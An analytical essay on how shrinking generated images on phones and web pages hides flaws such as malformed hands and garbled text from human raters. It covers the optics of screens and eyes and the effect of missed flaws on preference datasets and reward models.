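# How reduced display size affects human ratings of generated images

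## How a generated image reaches the rater's eye

An image generator produces pictures, usually from a short written description called a prompt. No agreed formula measures how good a picture is, so developers ask people. In a typical task, a rater sees two images made from the same prompt and picks the better one. In other tasks, the rater gives each image a score. People do this on websites, in chat channels and on phones, where a picture shares the screen with other pictures, text and buttons, so they often judge a copy much smaller than the file the generator produced.

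The image's native size is the width and height of that file in pixels. Its display size is the size at which the rater sees it, given in screen pixels or as a physical width. A figure with three arms is obvious at almost any display size, but a hand with six fingers or a shop sign in garbled letters may be plain in the full file and impossible to make out in a small copy. Flaws small enough that their visibility depends on display size are called fine artefacts here.

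A fine artefact that raters miss can matter long after the rating, because developers reuse the ratings. They collect them in a preference dataset, which holds many prompts, pairs of images and records of which image the rater picked. On this dataset they train a reward model, a program that takes an image (usually with its prompt) and returns a score, so that the image people picked scores higher in as many pairs as possible. The reward model can then replace the raters at very little cost. Developers use it to select the best of several outputs, or they adjust the generator itself until its images score higher. If one image of a pair has a malformed hand and the display is too small to show it, the rater chooses on other grounds, perhaps the warmer light, and the dataset records a choice that has nothing to do with the hand. If this happens in most such pairs, training does little to make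 the reward model score bad hands lower, and tuning a generator against that model does little to improve the hands it draws. How far this happens in practice has to be measured, and the size at which the reward model itself receives the image complicates the question.

### From the file to the screen

Suppose a web page shows a generated image that is 1024 pixels wide and 1024 high. The page sets the image's width in CSS (Cascading Style Sheets), the language that governs web page layout, usually in CSS pixels, written "px". A CSS pixel does not necessarily correspond to one device pixel, which is a dot on the screen. *CSS Values and Units Module Level 3*, a specification from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines a device pixel as the smallest unit of area that can show the device's full range of colours. On an ordinary colour screen, it is a tiny patch with a red, a green and a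 blue part.

The CSS pixel is closer to a unit of apparent size. W3C ties it to a "reference pixel", which is the apparent size of one dot on a 96-dot-per-inch screen at arm's length, or 1/96 inch (about 0.26 mm) seen from 28 inches (71 cm). On a screen viewed from 3.5 metres, the same unit should measure about 1.3 mm. For screens, W3C recommends that one CSS pixel equal the whole number of device pixels nearest to this reference. That number is one on a desktop monitor of ordinary density and higher on denser screens. *KonX* (Wiedemann, Hosu and colleagues, 2022), a study of how people rate photographs at different sizes, reports ratios of up to 3:1 on Apple's Retina displays.

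This number is the device pixel ratio. W3C's *CSSOM View Module* (2013), a working draft on the measurements browsers make available to a page's scripts, defines it as the size of a CSS pixel divided by the size of a device pixel, in one dimension. So at a ratio of 3, each CSS pixel covers nine device pixels.

By default, as W3C explains elsewhere, a browser shows one image pixel per CSS pixel, so that a photograph of 600 by 400 pixels takes up 600 by 400 px. The example image would take up 1024 px. A page that has to fit two images side by side will often set a smaller width, say 512 px. The browser then works out how many device pixels the image must fill and resamples it, which means that it computes a new grid of colour values from the old one. If the new grid has fewer pixels than the file, the resampling is downsampling, and it removes the finest detail in the image. The reduction factor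 s gives the extent:

s = N ÷ (C × r)

Here N is the native width, C is the width in CSS pixels, r is the device pixel ratio, and s is the number of image pixels per device pixel along one side.

On a monitor with a ratio of 1, the example image at 512 px has a reduction factor of 2, and four image pixels merge into each device pixel. On a laptop with a ratio of 2, the factor is 1 and the screen holds every pixel of the file. Two raters can open the same page, see the picture at about the same apparent size, and receive very different amounts of detail. A researcher who knows only the CSS width cannot tell which of them saw what. Wiedemann and colleagues took this seriously enough to build a rating interface that matches image pixels to physical screen pixels one to one on every device, and they write that no earlier dataset in their field (automatic quality scoring of photographs) had ensured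 this. (A reduction factor below 1 means that the browser is enlarging the image. Enlargement adds no detail that the file lacks.)

Which detail goes depends on its spatial frequency, that is, on how rapidly brightness or colour changes across the image. A clear sky changes slowly and has low spatial frequency. Eyelashes, small print and the weave of a jacket have high spatial frequency. The simplest case is a row of stripes, where one light stripe and its dark neighbour make up one cycle. A screen needs at least two device pixels to show a cycle, one light and one dark, and each of those covers s image pixels. Hence:

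shortest surviving cycle = 2s image pixels (when s is 1 or more)

Any pattern that repeats more often than this blurs into an even tone or, if the resampling is crude, becomes a pattern that the file does not contain.

At a reduction factor of 4, the limit is a spacing of eight image pixels, so eyelashes six pixels apart merge into a dark smudge. A lone hair has no neighbour to merge with and stays on the screen, but fainter. If it is one pixel wide, averaging it into a device pixel that covers four image pixels across leaves it about a quarter of its contrast. The formula therefore applies to telling neighbouring details apart, which raters must do to count fingers or read letters.

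This limit is also a best case, because practical resampling weakens patterns somewhat coarser than the limit too, and reducing an image by a factor that isn't a whole number degrades it further. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, point out that a screen can reproduce a test pattern precisely only at its own resolution or at whole-number reductions of it. To test the resolutions in between without resampling, they mounted the screen on rails and moved it towards and away from the observer.

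### From the screen to the eye

What the rater can make out also depends on distance. The visual angle of an object is how large it appears to the eye, in degrees or in arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). For one pixel of the image it is:

a ≈ 3438 × (W ÷ N) ÷ D

Here W is the physical width of the displayed image, N is again the native width, and D is the viewing distance in the same unit as W. The result a is in arcminutes.

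W ÷ N is the width of one image pixel on the screen. Dividing it by the distance gives a small angle in radians, and a radian contains about 3438 arcminutes. The *Supplementary Information* to the study by Ashraf and colleagues gives the exact formula for a screen pixel, which uses an arctangent, but the difference is negligible for angles this small. Both formulas hold for the centre of the screen. Engineers often prefer the inverse measure, pixels per degree, which is 60 ÷ a.

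The traditional estimate of the smallest angle the eye can resolve comes from the optician's chart. Letters on the 20/20 line are 5 arcminutes high with features of 1 arcminute, which corresponds to 60 pixels per degree. According to the *Supplementary Information*, the chart mistakenly applied Helmholtz's value of 1 arcminute to a single feature, when Helmholtz had measured a full cycle of a wire grating and the correct value for a feature would have been half that. Ashraf and colleagues measured the limit by asking 18 observers which of two half-second intervals contained a fine grating rather than a blank field. For black-and-white patterns at the point of gaze, the average limit was 94 pixels per degree, and some individuals reached 120. Since a cycle takes two pixels, 94 pixels per degree equals 47 cycles per degree, and one pixel at that limit spans about 0.64 arcminutes. Black text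 on white and white text on black gave very similar values. The limit was 89 pixels per degree for red-green patterns and 53 for yellow-violet ones.

These numbers probably overstate the detail that someone rating images can see. The observers sat in a dark room, looked at high-contrast patterns, knew what they were looking for and learned after every trial whether they had been right. In the model that Ashraf and colleagues fitted to their data, sensitivity to contrast falls as stripes get finer, so a faint texture has to be coarser than a bold one to be visible. The limit is also lower away from the point of gaze, by a factor of 2.3 at 10 degrees for black-and-white patterns. An image 135 mm wide at 71 cm spans about 11 degrees, so a rater who looks at a face in the middle sees a hand near the edge less sharply and has to move their eyes to inspect it. All these measurements used gratings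 and text, so applying them to generated pictures is an inference, though I can think of no optical reason why it should fail.

Viewing distance is the quantity researchers are least likely to know. Wiedemann and colleagues did not ask participants to keep a fixed distance because this is hard to enforce when people work online from home, and because an uncomfortable posture may distort their judgement. In practice, researchers can therefore only estimate the visual angle of an image pixel to within a range.

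### Detail missing from the screen and detail too small for the eye

Downsampling removes detail from the displayed image, while a longer viewing distance leaves the detail on the screen but makes it too small to resolve. The table shows both effects for the same 1024-pixel file. The monitor and laptop rows use W3C's nominal CSS pixel and arm's length of 71 cm, and the phone rows assume an image 60 mm or 30 mm wide viewed from 40 cm. The values are illustrative and assume the average limit of the eye, 47 cycles per degree.

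| Display | CSS width | Device pixel ratio | Reduction factor | Visual angle of one image pixel (arcminutes) | Shortest cycle on the screen (image pixels) | Shortest cycle the eye resolves (image pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, full size | 1024 | 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Monitor, half size | 512 | 1 | 2 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Dense laptop screen, half size | 512 | 2 | 1 | 0.64 | 2 | 2.0 |
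| Phone, one image across | 360 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Phone, two images across | 180 | 3 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 5.1 |

The larger of the last two figures in a row is roughly the finest pattern that the rater can see. On the half-size monitor, the eye could resolve finer stripes than the screen can show, so leaning closer reveals no more detail in the image. A phone showing one image across has enough device pixels for the entire file, but an average viewer at 40 cm cannot resolve the finest patterns in it. Holding the phone closer would reveal more detail, but a denser screen would not.

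Zooming in eases both limits, provided that the browser has the full file. Enlarging the example image twofold on the half-size monitor lowers the reduction factor from 2 to 1 and raises the visual angle of an image pixel from 0.64 to 1.28 arcminutes. The rater then sees the image under the conditions in the top row of the table, but has to do some scrolling.

If the page has loaded a small copy instead, zooming makes the remaining detail easier to see but doesn't restore what was lost. When a site sends a copy 256 pixels wide to save bandwidth, the downsampling happens before the image reaches the rater's device. The reduction factor is then at least 4 on every screen, and no cycle shorter than eight pixels of the original survives. In the formula for s, the width of the copy replaces C × r whenever it is smaller. Raters on the same site may also receive different files. WebKit's *ScalesAndZooms*,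 a 2013 design note from the developers of a browser engine, describes how pages can send higher-resolution images to denser screens.

The kind of zoom also affects the size of the displayed image. W3C's 2013 draft distinguishes page zoom, which changes the window's size in CSS pixels, from pinch zoom, which magnifies the finished layout. Page zoom enlarges an image if its width is set in CSS pixels. If the width is set as a share of the window, page zoom may not enlarge the image, because the window's width in CSS pixels shrinks by the same factor that each CSS pixel grows. Pinch zoom enlarges the image in either case.

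Pinch zoom is also harder to detect afterwards than page zoom. The draft defines the device pixel ratio at the current page zoom but with pinch zoom fixed at 1, and MDN's *ScreenDetailed*, a reference page for web developers, confirms that the window's ratio includes page zoom in at least some browsers. A researcher who logs the ratio and the CSS width can therefore often reconstruct how page zoom changed the reduction factor, but the log does not show whether a rater on a phone pinch-zoomed to inspect a detail such as a hand.

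## Three views of what a small-display rating measures

Even researchers who know exactly how much of an image a rater could see must still decide what the rating is worth, and there are three views on this. On the distortion view, a small display spoils the measurement because raters cannot penalise a flaw they cannot see. On the ordinary-use view, the rating is valid because many people will see the image at a small size on an ordinary device. On the minor-factor view, display size matters little compared with the question raters answer, the time they spend, the training they get and the reward model that learns from the ratings. Few researchers defend any of these views outright. Some state one in passing, and others run a rating system that fits one without arguing for it.

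### The distortion view

Wiedemann and colleagues state this view most plainly, though they studied photographs, not generated images. They write that earlier researchers assumed ratings from one display size hold at another, and that their own experiment contradicts this. Shrinking a flawed photograph can raise its rating by hiding the flaws, and showing a flawless one in more detail can also raise its rating. If both effects occur, good and bad photographs should score closer together on a small display.

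Applying this to generated images is an inference, but the concern seems greater for them than for photographs. Blur usually spoils a whole photograph, whereas a generator can produce lovely light and a wrong hand in the same picture. Raters may therefore see the good parts of a small image and miss the bad ones. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura et al., 2025) sorts the flaws in generated pictures of people into five kinds. Its examples range from a cinematic look across the whole image to a backpack strap that merges into a denim jacket. A small copy keeps the cinematic look but may well hide the flaw in the strap.

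A short calculation shows how this could reverse a result. The inputs are invented for illustration and come from no study. The calculation uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning votes between pairs into scores, which Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024), in *Finding the Subjective Truth*, used to rank four image generators. If images A and B have strengths a and b, then:

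chance that A beats B = a ÷ (a + b)

Only the ratio of the strengths matters. With d for the natural logarithm of that ratio, the same formula becomes a logistic curve:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose A has better light and composition than B, worth 0.5 on the scale of d, but also has a malformed hand that costs it 1.0. A rater who notices the hand faces a gap of −0.5 and picks A with a probability of 38%. A rater who misses it faces a gap of +0.5 and picks A with a probability of 62%. If n is the share of raters who notice:

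A's share of the votes = 0.38n + 0.62(1 − n)

A gets about 40% of the votes and loses when 90% of raters notice the hand, but gets about 57% and wins when only 20% notice. The raters have the same tastes in both cases, and collecting more votes on the small display would only make the 57% estimate more precise.

The error then passes into training. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model, PickScore, with a formula of the same form. Such a model fits the votes best when the difference between its two scores equals the logarithm of the odds, which is −0.40 for the 40% result and +0.30 for the 57% result. If training on other pairs has set the value of A's light and composition at 0.5, fitting the small-display votes gives the hand a penalty of only 0.2, compared with 0.9 when the raters can see the hand.

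The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the flaw lowers a rating by less than 0.5, A wins no matter how many people notice it. If it lowers a rating by 3.0, A wins only if fewer than about 22% notice. A rater may also notice a flaw only partly, for example by sensing that a hand looks odd without being able to count the fingers.

Large flaws should still be visible on a small display. In *Playground v2.5*, a paper on an image generator, Li, Kamko and colleagues (2024) write that people are particularly sensitive to errors in hands, faces and torsos, and that an image with perfect lighting will probably be voted down if the face is malformed. They give no figures for this, but they ran their user studies inside a commercial product, so they had reason to know what its users complained about.

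### The ordinary-use view

Another view is that a rating should be judged by how the image will be used. If people will only see picture A as a small illustration beside an article, most of them won't notice the hand either, and they will enjoy the better light. The 57% is then a good forecast of what viewers will prefer. The 40% from inspection at full size is misleading, since a developer who chose B because of it would give most viewers a picture they like less.

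For photographs, Ghadiyaram and Bovik (2015) come closest to making this argument in *Massive Online Crowdsourced Study of Subjective and Objective Picture Quality*. Laboratory studies typically showed every image on one kind of display from a fixed distance. Ghadiyaram and Bovik object that the resulting scores may not match the quality people perceive on portable devices with varied resolutions. They instead collected more than 350,000 ratings of 1,162 photographs from over 8,100 people, who used whatever screens they had.

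Li and colleagues make a similar case for generated images. They call their own product "the best context to gather preference metrics", because its users are the people the images have to please. Each user saw a prompt with two images and picked the better one by some criterion, such as aesthetic preference. At least seven users judged every pair, and a generator won the pair only if it led by at least two votes. Their argument is about who should judge and in what setting, so it doesn't support using small images.

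The makers of two other datasets also used methods that suit the ordinary-use view, but they don't defend the display size that came with those methods. Kirstain and colleagues want the choices of people who wrote the prompt themselves, because paid workers don't know what the writer had in mind. As evidence, they asked friends and colleagues to predict which image the users had picked. The predictions had an accuracy of 68.0%, while random guessing scored 56.8%. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen distributed their comparisons through mobile apps, which makes small images likely, but they chose phones to reach a large and varied public. In total, 144,292 people in 145 countries took part.

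This view depends on the premise that people see many generated images only at small size, which none of these teams measured. Phones are common. In a web experiment reported in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,330 of the 1,664 participants used one. But a phone doesn't necessarily hide much detail, especially if its owner zooms in.

Reuse of the votes is a bigger difficulty for the ordinary-use view. The people who collect the votes may know that their own images will stay small, but a reward model trained on those votes can later score images for posters and full-screen viewing, where a bad hand is easy to see. It is also unclear whether people who view small images benefit when raters overlook hands. A rater choosing between A and B has to accept a worse hand to get better light, but a developer tuning a generator may be able to improve both, so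 that correcting the hands takes nothing away from the small-screen viewer. The ordinary-use view is strongest where the developer has to give up one for the other.

### The minor-factor view

This view has no single advocate. The studies that support it either varied something other than size or compared screens and found little difference.

The wording of the question is one such influence. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen asked people which of two images they preferred and, separately, which was more plausible and had fewer odd or impossible-looking things. The images and basic layout stayed the same. Stable Diffusion ranked last of the four generators on preference but second on plausibility, ahead of DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. The difference was small, since under the Bradley–Terry formula the published scores give Stable Diffusion 48% of the votes against DALL-E 3 on preference and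 51% on plausibility. An error had also spoiled Stable Diffusion's images for 19 of the 282 prompts. The researchers consider the effect negligible, but it may explain part of such a small change.

Besides asking a question, instructions can specify how annotators should weigh different flaws. In *HPSv3++* (2026), a paper on a reward model, annotators choose the best and worst of six images. When judging aesthetic quality, they must give severe structural errors priority over weaker signs of AI generation, and they cannot choose an image with clear structural collapse as the best. Such a rule makes annotators who see a malformed hand penalize it far more heavily.

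On the distortion view, a strict rule cannot make up for a flaw that most raters miss. Suppose that every rater who notices the hand in the earlier example refuses to pick A. If only 20% notice it, A still gets almost half the votes (0.8 × 0.62). The rule may raise the share who notice by prompting raters to check for bad hands, but only if the small image still shows the detail.

Viewing time also matters. Kamali and colleagues randomly varied how long people could look at an image before they judged whether it was real or generated. Accuracy in spotting generated images rose from 72% at one second to 82% at twenty. In the study by Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, a preference session of up to three comparisons took 12.5 seconds on average, or about four seconds per pair if there were three. Some raters may have looked too briefly to notice flaws that their screens displayed clearly.

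Kim and Kim's experiment comes closest to testing display size on generated images. Each participant classified 20 portraits as real or AI-generated, and those on PCs were right more often than those on phones by 3.65 percentage points, a gap in the direction the distortion view predicts. But participants chose their own device, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and people can detect a fake without preferring a real portrait. Among phone users, accuracy fell by about 0.6 points per year of age, so a six-year age difference went with about the same gap as the difference between devices. Phone users who said they had relied on texture scored 4 points higher than comparable users who had not, which suggests that some fairly fine cues remained visible on phones, at least in close-up portraits.

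The most direct support for the minor-factor view comes from studies of photographs and video. Ghadiyaram and Bovik found that neither device type nor viewing distance had much effect on ratings, but they checked only five images and say that distance may still matter. In *Large-Scale Study of Perceptual Video Quality*, Sinno and Bovik (2018) collected ratings of 585 videos from 4,776 people. For the 475 videos rated by both people with lower-resolution displays and people with higher-resolution displays, the two groups' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means that both groups put the videos in the same order. The correlation between groups at different viewing distances ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. Age made a larger difference, with a correlation of 0.79 between participants under 20 and those over 40.

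These figures have limited relevance to small images because the study tried to prevent the downsampling that the distortion view is about. Sinno and Bovik's groups had different screens, but the study excluded phones, required a display of at least 1280 by 720 pixels and set the browser's zoom to 100% so that it would not rescale the videos. The result suggests that researchers need not worry much about the choice between a laptop and a monitor, but they cannot infer from it what happens when a page shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width.

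The last part of the minor-factor view is that the reward model may shrink images before scoring them, which could limit what it learns even from raters who inspected every finger. *JoLT* (2026), a paper on generating high-resolution images, reports that three such models (HPSv2.1, ImageReward and PickScore) reduce every image to 224 by 224 pixels. A 1024-pixel image therefore shrinks by a factor of about 4.6, whatever size the raters saw. The three models' scores also did not consistently agree with the paper's user study. The researchers had some motive to discount those scores, since two of the three models ranked a rival method first, but that does not bear on the resizing.

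### Where the views part

The disagreement depends on four questions. One is which flaws become invisible at the display sizes people use. In the calculation, the result depended entirely on the share of raters who notice the hand. If flaws in hands and lettering stay visible in most rating interfaces, the distortion view applies only to skin texture and similar detail.

Another question is whether people's scores change with display size. A high rank correlation between scores at different sizes can be misleading, because the images may range from terrible to excellent, and raters will put such images in much the same order at any size. But a preference dataset usually pairs two images from the same prompt, and these can be so close in quality that one missed flaw decides the vote.

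It also matters which qualities raters favour in practice. Li and colleagues report that users preferred their new generator 4.8 times as often as SDXL, an older open model. The new generator had improved colour and contrast as well as better rendering of people, so the ratio cannot show which change led users to prefer it. Evidence that the labels don't reflect small flaws would support the distortion view, but it would not refute the ordinary-use view for images that are only displayed small, because missing those flaws does no harm there.

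Reward models may also miss details, adding to any neglect already in the labels. If a model cannot resolve a hand at 224 pixels, showing raters larger images will do little to improve its scores. If it works from larger images, the raters' display may instead limit how accurate those scores are.

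## Which flaws disappear when an image is reduced

Whether a flaw disappears in a small copy depends mainly on its size in the frame and its contrast with its surroundings, and less on its type. A sixth finger is obvious in a close-up of a hand, but in a street scene it may be too small to appear on the screen at all. The estimates in this section are inferred from the optics of screens and eyes, not from tests in which raters searched for flaws at several sizes.

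### The same image on a phone and on a monitor

Suppose a rating page on a phone shows two images side by side. Each image is 1024 pixels wide but fills only 510 device pixels, a reduction by a factor of 2.0. On a screen with 460 pixels per inch, each image is 28 mm wide. At a distance of 30 cm, each original pixel spans about 0.32 arcminutes, so a letter 20 pixels high spans 6.3 arcminutes and a finger 12 pixels wide spans 3.8.

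A desktop monitor with 96 pixels per inch can show the same file at one device pixel per image pixel. From 60 cm, each image pixel spans 1.5 arcminutes, the letter about 30 and the finger about 18. Everything looks nearly five times larger than on the phone.

Someone with 20/20 vision can just read a letter 5 arcminutes high. The letter on the monitor is six times that height, while the one on the phone is barely taller than 5 arcminutes. A letter of 16 image pixels would be exactly 5 arcminutes high on the phone. Many people see better than 20/20, and an observer at the average limit that Ashraf and colleagues measured could in principle read a letter of about 10 image pixels on this phone. That is also the smallest legible letter the screen can show, because an E needs at least five rows of device pixels, three for its bars and two for the gaps. Holding the phone closer would therefore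 help a rater with average eyesight very little.

People recognise a letter on the optician's chart by its strokes, and a finger is more like one stroke than a whole letter. On the 20/20 line, letters are 5 arcminutes high and their strokes are a fifth of that, so a finger at 3.8 arcminutes is almost four times as wide as a stroke. The rater can see that the finger is there, but whether they can count it depends on the gaps on either side.

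### Malformed hands

Hands deserve the closest look because generators get them wrong so often. In *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) had annotators put boxes around badly drawn body parts in images from four generators. In the validation set, 4,875 of the 7,528 boxes (65%) contain a hand. The share was 39% for DALL-E 2 and 62% for SDXL, but about 86% for DALL-E 3 and 87% for Midjourney, which made fewer errors overall. All four generators are old by now, but the pattern suggests that as generators improve, a larger share of the remaining errors are in hands, which are small and intricate.

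Different flaws in a hand leave different signals in the image. *SALART-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models understand visible flaws, distinguishes between wrong counts of small parts, parts that merge or separate, and parts that are misshapen. An extra finger adds one light bar to the row of fingers and dark gaps. When two fingers merge, the only signal may be a missing gap a few pixels wide. A hand that has collapsed into a lump has the wrong outline, a coarse feature that remains visible much longer as the image shrinks. *HandRefiner* (2023), a paper on repairing malformed hands, likewise treats hand shape as a lower-frequency feature and texture as a higher-frequency one.

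To count fingers, a rater has to resolve the spacing from one finger to the next. A hand's width is roughly a twentieth of a person's height, and four fingers share that width, so the spacing is about an eightieth of the height. The table applies this rule of thumb to a 1024-pixel image on the two displays.

| What the image shows | Finger spacing (image pixels) | On the phone (device pixels) | On the phone (arcminutes) | On the monitor (arcminutes) |
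|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a hand 512 pixels wide | 128 | 64 | 40 | 194 |
| Person 1024 pixels tall | 12.8 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 19 |
| Person 512 pixels tall | 6.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Person 256 pixels tall | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Person 128 pixels tall | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

One finger and one gap must together span at least 2 device pixels for the phone to show them, and about 1.3 arcminutes for the average eye to see them. A sixth finger in the close-up far exceeds both limits. It also exceeds them on a person who fills the frame from head to foot, whose fingers are about as wide as the 12-pixel finger in the example. When the person takes up a quarter of the frame's height, the fingers merge into one patch of skin on the phone but remain separate on the monitor. In a crowd where each person is 128 pixels tall, the file itself has too few pixels to separate the fingers, so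 no display could show the extra one.

The 512-pixel person is the uncertain case. The finger spacing exceeds both limits, but those limits apply to bold stripes, and the gap between two fingers is often a thin shadow on skin. If the shadow is one image pixel wide, reducing the image by a factor of 2 leaves it with at most half its contrast. A finger that sticks out against a dark coat is much easier to count than one pressed against its neighbour. On this phone, a rater would probably notice a sixth finger on a spread hand but miss two fused fingers.

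Generators may also make most of their errors in small parts of an image, where a small display hides them best. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Image Synthesis Tasks*, noticed that faces and hands generally come out better when they are prominent in the image. They suggest this is because training photographs tend to show people large and centred, and because training penalises an error more when it covers more of the picture. They were describing older generators and gave no figures. If the pattern still holds, counting errors on large hands would underestimate how many errors a phone hides.

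### How large the annotated flaws are

The dataset published with *SALART-VQA*, called *SalArt VQA*, provides real flaw sizes for these calculations. It gives the pixel coordinates of a box around the flaw in each flawed image. The first five flaws listed are all in hands, and their boxes range from 103 by 53 pixels to 172 by 227. Coordinates on these images run up to 512, which suggests the files are 512 pixels wide. If so, the boxes cover between 2% and 15% of the image.

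All five hands would remain large on the phone in the example. A 512-pixel file shown at 510 device pixels loses almost nothing to downsampling, and each image pixel spans 0.63 arcminutes. If the smallest hand had five fingers lying across the short side of its box, they would still be about 11 pixels apart, or nearly 7 arcminutes. The whole image would have to shrink to about 100 device pixels wide before that spacing reached the limits of the screen and the eye. The same hands in a 1024-pixel version would be just as visible because they would fill the same share of the frame.

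However, the boxes enclose the hand, and the flaw inside may be much smaller. In one of the five images it is a false connection between two fingers, and in another it is a hand divided into two parts. The selection also favours large flaws. Zhang, Sun and colleagues went through about 13,000 generated images and kept those with a simple composition and one obvious, easily described defect. They warn that their benchmark does not measure how often flaws occur in practice. The five boxes show that some malformed hands remain easily visible when images are displayed side by side on a phone, but not what share of malformed hands do.

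Two larger datasets classify flaws by type. For *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), annotators outlined 18,202 flaws in images from 13 generators. Of these, 56% were errors in edges and shapes, 17% in the structure of objects, 11% in symbols, 10% in textures and under 2% in colour. In the dataset behind *LEGION* (2025), a paper on a model that locates and explains flaws, 89% of 26,566 flaws were structural, a class that includes distorted text. Another 5% belonged to a class covering colour, texture, noise, blur and artistic style.

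Texture flaws are the most certain to disappear when an image is reduced. If annotators are right that they make up a tenth of flaws or less, whether most flaws remain visible will depend on how large they are. But annotators can only outline flaws they notice, and those who worked on *LEGION* were told to discard images whose flaws were entirely imperceptible, so faint texture flaws are probably more common than the counts suggest.

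### Garbled text

An error in a letter is often a single missing, doubled or bent stroke. On the phone, a rater can check the spelling of a headline with letters 100 pixels high, which span 32 arcminutes. Between about 16 and 10 pixels, whether the rater can do this depends on eyesight and contrast. Below that, the rater can no longer check the spelling but still sees that there is writing. The length of the lines, the spaces between words, the colour of the ink and any clearly crooked line also remain visible, because they are coarser than the letters.

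When an image is too small for its text to be legible, raters have no reason to suspect that the text is garbled, because correctly spelled text would look much the same. The outline of a collapsed hand, however, may still look odd at sizes well below the point where its fingers merge.

Much of the writing in generated scenes is small. The examples in *LEGION* include an unreadable number plate on a pink truck and illegible writing on a yellow sign next to a vase. The characters on a number plate are roughly a twenty-fifth as high as a car is wide. If a car seen from the front fills half the width of a 1024-pixel image, the characters are about 20 pixels high, like the letter in the example, and the phone rater can just read them. If the car fills a quarter of the width, they are about 10 pixels high, and few raters will be able to read them.

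The problem is worse for text-heavy images because text is their subject. In *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of 14 image models and found that the models performed worst on material such as screenshots and information graphics. An information graphic with 40 lines of text down a 1024-pixel image has about 26 pixels per line. In an ordinary typeface, capitals are then about 15 pixels high and small letters about 11, or 4.7 and 3.5 arcminutes on the phone. Both are smaller than the letters on the 20/20 line. On the monitor they span about 23 and 17 arcminutes, and anyone who reads the graphic will find the errors. A small display therefore hides flaws in the kinds of images that models generate worst and that people cannot use unless the text is right.

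### Smeared texture

Skin, hair, cloth and gravel look realistic because their brightness changes across a few pixels. When a generator smears such a surface, it leaves out this fine detail, but reducing the image removes the same detail from a well-drawn surface too. For example, if a phone can't show patterns that repeat more often than every four image pixels, a blue jacket with a weave that repeats every three pixels will look the same flat blue as a jacket the generator smeared.

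Unwanted grain fades in a similar way. If it varies independently from pixel to pixel, averaging blocks of two by two pixels halves its strength, and a reduction factor of 4 cuts it to a quarter. Coarser features remain, such as the surface's average colour, shading and broad highlights. A face that looks waxy only because it lacks pores will not look waxy on a phone, but one with a large, even shine may.

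A slightly smeared edge can look sharp once the image is reduced. Suppose an edge that should change from dark to light within one or two pixels takes four. On the monitor, the edge spans 6 arcminutes and looks soft. On the phone, it spans two device pixels, or 1.3 arcminutes, which is at the limit of what the average eye can resolve, so it looks crisp. A heavier blur of 20 pixels still covers ten device pixels on the phone and remains visible. A rater using the phone might therefore rank a slightly smeared image equal to a sharp one, or above it if its colours are better.

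Texture flaws can be hard to see even at full size. In discussing where its model fails, *LEGION* notes that very subtle flaws covering a small area, often minor distortions or unnatural textures in portraits, can be difficult even for the human eye to perceive. A larger display would show this detail, but some raters would still miss it.

### Seams and joins

A seam is a place where two parts of an image fail to fit together. Whether it stays visible after reduction depends on what differs between the two sides. If one half of a sky is slightly greener than the other, averaging neighbouring pixels blurs the boundary by a pixel or so but leaves the colour of each half unchanged. The edge between them stays visible as long as the two areas are large enough to see. The eye resolves colour less finely than brightness, but this hardly matters for areas that large.

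A seam between two parts of an image disappears when the image is reduced if the two sides differ only in fine texture. For example, a gravel path might be crisp on the left and smeared on the right, with the same average brightness. Once the individual stones are too small for the screen to show, both sides become the same even grey. A seam that consists of a thin bright line fades as the image shrinks, and may stay visible on a smooth wall but be lost among leaves.

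The two visible parts of a partly hidden object can also be misaligned. A shelf that passes behind someone's head may come out 8 pixels too high on the other side. On the phone, this offset is 4 device pixels, or 2.5 arcminutes. That is smaller than a letter on the 20/20 line of an eye chart, but a rater who compares the two sides can still see it because it displaces a bold edge.

An experiment in *LEGION* gives a rough idea of how much detecting flaws depends on fine detail. The researchers blurred images, then used two AI models to mark the flawed regions. The strongest blur replaced each pixel with a weighted average over an area of up to 15 by 15 pixels. Their own model's F1 score, which balances missed flaws against false alarms, fell by 9%, from 37.0 to 33.5. The score of the older model by Zhang, Xu and colleagues fell by 24%. Blurring removes fine detail much as downsampling does,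 so the newer model must have relied mostly on fairly coarse features. But it missed many flaws even without the blur, and those it found may have been the larger and bolder ones. Human raters could also lose more than a model does, because the eye has difficulty with small visual angles.

### Larger files

Displayed at the same width of 510 device pixels, a file 2048 pixels wide is reduced by a factor of 4, and one 4096 pixels wide by a factor of 8. The larger factor alone does not make a hand harder to see. If a generator draws the same picture with twice as many pixels in each direction, the hand is twice as wide in the file but the same width on the phone.

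A higher reduction factor hides flaws whose size is fixed in pixels. A 20-pixel letter in the 2048-pixel file spans 3.2 arcminutes and 5 device pixels, just enough for the screen to render it and the average eye to read it. A letter of the same pixel size in the 4096-pixel file is illegible. A higher factor also hides one-pixel seams, grain, and edges that are soft by a few pixels.

Larger files can also contain errors too fine for smaller ones. If the person occupies an eighth of the image height, their fingers are 1.6 pixels apart in a 1024-pixel image and merge together. In a 4096-pixel image they are 6.4 pixels apart, so the generator can draw individual fingers and get their number wrong. On the phone, the fingers are still half an arcminute apart, too close for the rater to count. As native sizes grow, a small display therefore shows a smaller share of the errors a file can contain,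 even if the generator draws large hands perfectly.

### Flaws that raters can see but do not look for

A rater may also overlook a flaw that is clearly visible. Larger images would do little to prevent this, so display size may not explain every comparison won by an image with a badly drawn hand.

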